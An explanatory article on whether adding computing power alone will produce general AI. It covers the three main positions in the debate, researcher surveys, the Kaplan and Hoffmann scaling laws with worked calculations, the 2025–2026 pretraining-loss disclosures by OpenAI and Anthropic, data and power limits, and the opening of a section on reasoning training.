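# Will more computing power alone produce general AI? Three positions and the evidence between them

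## The question and the three answers to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. For years, the companies that build the largest AI systems have improved them mainly by using more computing power, and researchers disagree about whether this will lead to AGI. Some expect today's methods to get there if companies keep adding computing power. Others think these methods are a sound base but still need one or more new ideas. A third group thinks systems of the present design cannot reach AGI at any size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

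### Models, tokens and compute

In this field, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers start with random parameter values, run the model over an enormous collection of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process is called training, and its long first stage, on general text, is called pretraining. Later stages use other signals, such as human ratings of the model's answers.

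Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture (a design for a model's internal computation) that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates how much every token should draw on the tokens before it. During training, the hardware can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which is a large part of why engineers could make transformers so big.

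Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations. For transformers a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of training compute for the most capable models at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold, five years multiply it by about 3,000. A model also uses compute each time it answers, and the longer it works on a problem the more it uses.

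Researchers measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach. These scores can be misleading because test questions can leak into the training text and developers can tune a model to a closely watched test.

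### What counts as AGI

The definition at the top is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model likely marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less definite under questioning, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says AGI by year's end") reported that an OpenAI executive put progress towards AGI at 80% and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The announcement that AGI has likely begun and the estimate that it is 80% complete cannot both describe the same threshold.

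Opinions vary more widely outside the company. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but clumsy. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the term was fashionable, counters that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, another veteran, finds that Astra speeds up his work but does nothing he could not do himself.

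Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, it is settled that scaling leads to AGI. Under stricter definitions the question is open, and the choice of definition shifts forecasts by decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and of the full automation of labour by 2116. Sarma and colleagues also describe a definition by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, from reasoning to memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

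### The three positions and who holds them

Scaling optimists claim that today's methods, given more compute and ordinary engineering, will reach AGI. The best-known of them is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and at Davos in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He argues partly by extrapolating from how fast abilities have been rising. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed statement of the position.

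Breakthrough realists accept the base but deny that it is complete. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, seems to belong in this group. In an undated remark in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of similar remarks, he says that half of the laboratory's effort goes to scaling, which leaves half for other work. Alan Mackworth, a roboticist, took a similar position in March 2025 in the chapter he chaired for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied machines with human-level performance. He thought researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks, and asked whether the rest would require a new synthesis of AI and control theory.

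Architectural sceptics hold that the design of current AI models is itself the obstacle. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a February 2025 interview that human-level AI will not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as quoted in Fortune (2025). He would replace them with systems that learn an internal model of the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, goes further and doubts deep learning as a whole, which is the training of many-layered neural networks, including transformers. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) makes the strongest form of the claim, arguing that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". The preprint relies mostly on philosophical arguments and is weak evidence, but it makes clear what would refute its claim.

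Not everyone fits one of the three positions. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says that "it's hard to know what we need". A researcher may also expect steady gains from scale and still foresee large changes of architecture from one generation of systems to the next. People also interpret the same facts differently. The AAAI panel, as The Decoder summarises it, found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past episodes. An optimist can see these as engineering problems, a realist as problems that need new ideas, and a sceptic as results of a single underlying cause.

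The three positions lead to different predictions. The dates below are the ones Sarma and colleagues give for the closest equivalents in their own scheme.

| Position | Larger models | Tasks unlike the training data | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling optimist | Gains continue and carry over to most cognitive work | Failures shrink with each generation | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Breakthrough realist | Gains continue but leave particular gaps | Failures persist in the gaps until someone supplies the missing idea | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
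| Architectural sceptic | Scores rise on familiar material while general ability levels off | Models stay brittle at any size | 2050s or later |

People on all sides expect higher benchmark scores, so those scores alone cannot separate the three positions. Sarma and colleagues would instead check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar reasoning, questions of cause and effect, and long problems with many steps. Success would support the optimists, while flat or brittle performance after such a large increase in computing power would strengthen the case against the architecture. However, nobody yet has a reliable test for distinguishing real generalisation from very good interpolation between familiar examples.

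### How RAND divides the field

Sarma and colleagues call the scaling optimists "scaling maximalists" and group everyone who doubts that scale is enough as "paradigm shift advocates". This second group ranges from people who want targeted improvements to deep learning, who are breakthrough realists, to people who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits, who are mostly architectural sceptics. Language models drafted most of the text, which Sarma and colleagues directed and checked, and they endorse no forecast.

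The fit is loose, as LeCun's views show. Sarma and colleagues cite his alternative design among the innovations at the nearer end and his criticism of language models among the arguments at the sceptical end. Both placements are fair, because he rejects language models as the route to human-level AI but keeps neural networks. His timing fits neither end well. In October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities, which is much sooner than the 2050s. People who agree on how radical a change is needed can disagree on how long it will take, so the last column of the table is the weakest of the three tests.

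RAND's remaining camp, the "economic skeptics", asks a separate question, how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. They expect factories, regulators, company habits and political opposition to slow that change. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often treat as one: the first system with the ability, its wide use, and its measurable effect on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Slow change in the labour market is weak evidence about whether transformers can reach AGI.

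### Three meanings of "compute alone"

Much of the remaining quarrel comes from the phrase "compute alone", which people use for at least three different claims.

**Scaling a fixed recipe** means adding parameters, tokens and compute while keeping the same architecture, training objective and kind of data. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2022 that a widely capable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI agents, quotes this line as the case for a single large model. Few people now argue that this approach alone will produce AGI. Even RAND's scaling maximalists allow for incremental improvements to the algorithms.

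**More compute plus ordinary engineering** is the answer that allows for improvements skilled teams make routinely: cleaner or synthetic data, tools, document retrieval, and a written chain of reasoning before the answer. This is what most scaling optimists mean. *Position* comes close to this view. It argues that scaling works but brings diminishing returns, and that systems of agents are the way past the bottleneck. Whether such a system counts as ordinary engineering or a new idea is partly a matter of taste.

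**Companies can use compute for research into new ways of building AI.** If AI systems can do AI research, a company can get new ideas by running more of these systems. In Amodei's account, models that are good at coding and research help produce the next generation, which is better at both. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

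Some disputes disappear once the meaning of the question is fixed. Reasoning models and tool use followed GPT-4, and *AGI, ASI, A*I* asks where the field would be if people had said three years earlier that nothing else was needed. That is a good objection to the claim that scaling a fixed recipe is enough, because the recipe did change. It doesn't count against the claim that compute plus engineering is enough, because an optimist can count both advances as the engineering they had in mind. The two sides agree about what happened and differ over what to call it. LeCun's sentence about "just scaling up LLMs" is also compatible with Amodei's loop of self-improving research, because today's models might help invent AGI even if scaling them up never turns them into it.

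The remaining disagreement is narrower, and evidence can help settle it. According to Sarma and colleagues, some sceptics argue that current architectures cannot invent their successors, because doing so takes conceptual leaps that these architectures cannot reliably make. If so, using compute for automated research would produce many small improvements but no new paradigm. Optimists of the research kind have to reject this argument, while those of the engineering kind can stay neutral. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) draws similar distinctions for the step from AGI to superintelligence, listing scaling, paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents and recursive self-improvement as separate routes.

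### What researchers said in 2025

In the survey in the AAAI report of March 2025, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Sceptics quote this figure more often than any other.

The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so the people who train the largest models were at most a small minority, though they also have the most to gain from optimism. Respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI theme, a smaller and self-selected group.

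The wording of the survey question matters more than the sample. "Current AI approaches" is broader than language models, and each respondent had to decide whether new training stages or tools count as scaling up. TechSpot reported that the question was about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", which narrows it to enlarging the fixed recipe. A respondent who understood it that way could answer "very unlikely" and still agree with Amodei about the date.

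Of the respondents who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of the AAAI members asked did not think neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. These findings support the breakthrough realists at least as well as the sceptics, because a hybrid system can still include neural networks.

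Researchers gave all these answers before GPT-5 and a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra, when reasoning models were only months old. Researchers don't seem to have been asked the scaling question again in any later survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but a person can hold that view along with any of the three positions.

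## Pretraining: from the scaling laws to GPT-5 and after

Optimists point first to pretraining, which has the longest and most regular record. As a model grows and trains on more text, its error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve, and since 2020 companies have used that curve to decide how large a model to build. Nobody has found an equally regular curve for how much ability a model gains as its error falls.

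### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the optimists their historical argument. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

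Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and according to Sutton they took the result badly.

The essay is about which kind of method works best over decades. It doesn't show that one particular method, such as predicting text with a transformer, will be enough to reach AGI. Someone had to invent search and learning too, so a breakthrough realist can accept everything in the essay and still expect the next general method to be different from text prediction with transformers.

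### Loss and perplexity

The scaling laws are about a single number, the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

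loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln(probability of the token that actually came next),

where T is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. One that gave it a probability of one half each time would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity", and they measure it on text held out from training. The value depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so losses from two laboratories are usually not comparable.

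*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the optimists' reason for caring about the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor, and thinks the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training this compressor. On that view, the loss measures progress in the intelligence those techniques rely on. A sceptic would answer that the loss measures how well a model matches the kind of text people have already written.

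### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers at OpenAI that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever size one starts from. They found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

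Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by a few per cent. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, stayed a roughly constant amount above the loss on text like the training data as both fell. A company could now train a few small models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate how well a model a hundred times more expensive would predict text, before paying to train it.

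Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend in their data but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually", since the loss cannot fall below zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times more text. Many laboratories did roughly this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

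### Hoffmann's formula, term by term

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind. In one set of experiments they fixed compute at nine levels and varied model size within each. Small models lacked capacity and large ones ran out of compute before they had trained on enough text, so each level had a best size in between. As compute increased, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so a laboratory that doubles one should double the other.

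Kaplan and colleagues had missed this partly because of how they set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The rate normally shrinks during a run, but they had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made models trained on less text perform worse than they could have. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam questions, more than seven points higher.

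They summed up the results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

**E** is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people can continue a sentence in many reasonable ways. No amount of compute can remove it. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69.

**A/N^α** is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size. A transformer with N parameters cannot represent every pattern in the text, even with perfect training. The fitted values are A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.

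**B/D^β** is the extra loss from limited training. The model trains on only D tokens for a finite number of steps, so it doesn't reach the best settings its size allows. The fitted values are B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The two penalties together make up the reducible error, the part that scaling can remove. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 0.25.

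Now take ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which needs 100 times the compute. The penalty for size shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the penalty for training by 10^0.28, or 1.9:

0.04 + 0.09 ≈ 0.12.

A hundred times the compute roughly halves the reducible error. Because E stays the same, the total loss falls by a much smaller fraction, from about 1.94 to 1.81, and the perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1. The next hundredfold increase would halve the reducible error again, to about 0.06. It would take a hundred times as much compute as the previous one and lower the loss by half as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each hundredfold increase takes about three years.

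The formula's exact constants are less certain than its fame suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit had stopped too early because the DeepMind team had averaged a quantity they should have summed. Its error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, the floor in the worked example is higher and the reducible error smaller, but a hundredfold increase in compute still removes a little over half of that error, reducing it from 0.157 to 0.069.

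Extrapolation is a bigger worry. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well but predicts larger runs poorly, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curvature but left it for future work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory, therefore treats scaling laws as local empirical fits whose slopes may differ between ranges.

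Diminishing returns are part of the law, so finding them in practice is not evidence against it. Optimists and sceptics can agree on the calculation above and still disagree about whether the step from 0.25 to 0.12 is worth having.

### What a small fall in error buys

The same small drop in average loss can come with a large improvement in what a model can do, or with almost none. Suppose that one token in 200 depends on getting a step of a calculation right, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by (ln 9)/200, or about 0.011, while the model goes from usually failing at the calculation to usually succeeding. Slightly better guesses at every token could lower the loss by the same amount, with almost no practical benefit.

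This is why the argument over "emergent" abilities mattered. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. To optimists, this suggested that further scaling would bring abilities nobody had yet seen. The same prospect worried people concerned with safety.

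Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

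| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column seems to jump suddenly from zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the jump became a gradual improvement.

Their reply explains many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter to someone who needs all of a sum, a working program or a proof to be right. For that purpose, the right-hand column is the relevant score. A smooth curve drawn afterwards also doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the ability. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. thezvi (2026) quotes the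 remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a survey of the reactions.

Smooth improvement supports the optimists' case because it suggests that abilities that seem absent may already be improving below the test's threshold. But if most jumps come from the scoring, the optimists lose some of their best evidence that scale can suddenly produce new kinds of ability, and the sceptics' question about unfamiliar tasks remains open.

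### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In 2025 many observers decided that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. It was expensive to run, and it did worse on mathematics and coding than smaller models that had gone through reasoning training, which rewards a model for worked solutions that reach a checkable answer. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. GPT-5 followed in August. After waiting more than two years, people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many found it only moderately better than the models it replaced. By November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was saying the age of scaling was over.

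Defenders of scaling first replied with overall scores. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by as much as the best models gain in an average year, though it came out only half a year later. The comparison overstates GPT-5's advance, because GPT-4.5 was not the best model available when it was released. Defenders have stronger evidence in Epoch AI's later finding that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links the change to the arrival of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, it found that three of four measures of progress had sped up, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

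So progress as a whole had not slowed in 2025. But if reasoning training caused the acceleration, pretraining might still have stalled, and outsiders could not check because companies kept their pretraining losses secret. Then, on 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the first scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

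Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The values below come from a report on his charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"). Each company measured loss on its own data in its own units, so losses can be compared only within the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
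|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 showed the usual gains from scaling. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 disappointed because o1 and o3, with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, had gained 15 and 22 points from reasoning training. Customers had little reason to pay for a very large model when a smaller one with the newer training did better.

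GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because it wasn't built on a much stronger base model. According to thezvi, the pretraining losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although almost three years separate the two models. Except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion some people drew from it, that bigger pretraining runs had stopped helping.

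The table also supports Kaplan's main complaint about loss as a measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its capability but no maximum. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but differ by ten points. Such gains come from later training, so they count in favour of scaling only for those who class that training as ordinary engineering.

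### What the models of 2026 showed

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

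GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an internal model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token about a 40% chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. Although that change looks modest, Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76. He expects further abilities with large effects to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks another run of basic advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

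Anthropic's losses follow a similar but less dramatic pattern. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Counting internal models, they fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the early part of the curve. The test also consists entirely of code, so a laboratory that added more code to its training mix would improve on this test faster than on text in general. Raschka suggests that some recent gains may come from decisions about how much code to include. Still, Anthropic measured different models on different data and also found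 a faster fall in 2026, which a pure artefact at OpenAI would not explain. The claim that pretraining had hit a wall in 2025 now looks wrong.

OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether compute overcame the wall, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka says he would still like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its models' progress came from moving along an old scaling curve and how much from moving to a better one.

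gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a plain explanation that mixes the two. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem with a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. The company then had a lot of unused computing power and could take several steps up in quick succession. On this account the fast fall in 2026 is partly the slow years of 2024 and 2025 catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend the steep line far into the future. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat and doesn't claim to know that it is right.

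METR found that the Epoch index of general ability shows no acceleration in 2026 comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a later note in which METR suggests that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, so a stronger base model need not give a proportionally better final score. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Another possible explanation is that the index, which is based on benchmarks, registers a gain in next-token prediction only after some delay.

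The blogger nostalgebraist splits the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running post with recent additions. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reasoning training, which the two companies adopted a year apart. If so, the new pretraining contributed less to the recent rise in Claude's scores than the falling loss suggests. Both companies were changing several things at once in 2026, and the published figures are too sparse to separate the effects.

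### How much came from compute

A disclosure by Anthropic on 4 December also makes compute look less important. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Kaplan and is now Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models take. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that set new highs, each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less.

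Chinchilla was trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations, so a model trained with 10²⁶ used about 170 times as many. By Hoffmann's formula, with 2022 training methods, that increase would have cut the reducible error by somewhat more than half. Chinchilla got about a third of the MMLU exam questions wrong, while the Claude models of 2026 can carry out long pieces of professional work. It is hard to believe that this reduction alone accounts for the difference. The rest must have come from better data, better pretraining methods and the later stages of training.

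Kaplan, writing as an insider, draws the same conclusion. He says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in ability, so much so that a model's loss predicts its ability much better than its training compute does. In the formula, a better method lowers the constants A and B or raises the exponents α and β, so the same compute yields a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues urged others in 2022 to work on raising the exponents.

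*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the different sources of growth in AI computing over the past decade. Better hardware has increased compute per dollar about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so total compute has grown nearly fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, improved about threefold a year on older measurements and sixfold on a newer one. The report multiplies the growth in compute by the lower algorithmic figure to estimate that "effective compute" has grown about tenfold a year.

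On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, compute accounts for about 55% of this growth if algorithms improve threefold a year and about 42% if they improve sixfold. The split is roughly even, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. This excludes the view that scaling the fixed recipe explains recent progress, but fits the view that compute plus engineering explains it. The second view fits better still because Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes that added up, and few to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

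The split may also understate compute's contribution, because laboratories find better methods by running experiments, and more computers let them run more experiments. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, yet he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company that halved its computing power would also make less algorithmic progress. How much less is unknown, and optimists and realists would probably give very different estimates.

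### Data, power and chips to 2030

Scaling also needs text, electricity and chips, and one of them could run short before anyone finds out what further scaling would achieve. Text is the most likely to limit the original pretraining method. Because model size and training data have to grow together, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 292 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the total stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032.

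Power and chips seem to allow larger training runs than the stock of public text does. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of advanced chips. If training runs grew fivefold a year from 10²⁶ operations in 2026, they would reach about 6 × 10²⁸ by 2030. That is within the estimated limit on power, but about three times what the stock of public text can support on the 2022 recipe. Both sets of estimates date from 2024, and companies' later spending commitments on data centres may have raised the limits on power and chips.

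Developers can work around a shortage of text by repeating it, adding images and video, or having models produce new material. Genewein and colleagues think that data AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world may replace human text fairly smoothly as training material. They consider it plausible that effective compute will grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, and just as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

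The formula gives a rough estimate of how much further the original recipe could reduce error. A model with 10 trillion parameters trained on all 292 trillion tokens would have a reducible error of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. If the curve holds that far beyond the data that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, scaling would have removed four-fifths of the reducible error that remained in 2022 by the time the text ran out.

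## Reasoning training and the mathematical proofs of 2026

Much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from reasoning training. In this form of reinforcement learning, engineers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. By late 2026, models trained this way had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

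### How a training step works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version. They started with a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. One step goes like this:

1. The model gets 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. An attempt has up to 12,288 tokens of working, followed by a solution.
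2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody marks the working.
3. The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
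4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become slightly more probable, and the tokens in the others slightly less.

A successful attempt may contain useless or mistaken lines, and this step reinforces them too. Over many thousands of attempts, the effect mostly averages out because helpful lines appear more often in successful attempts.

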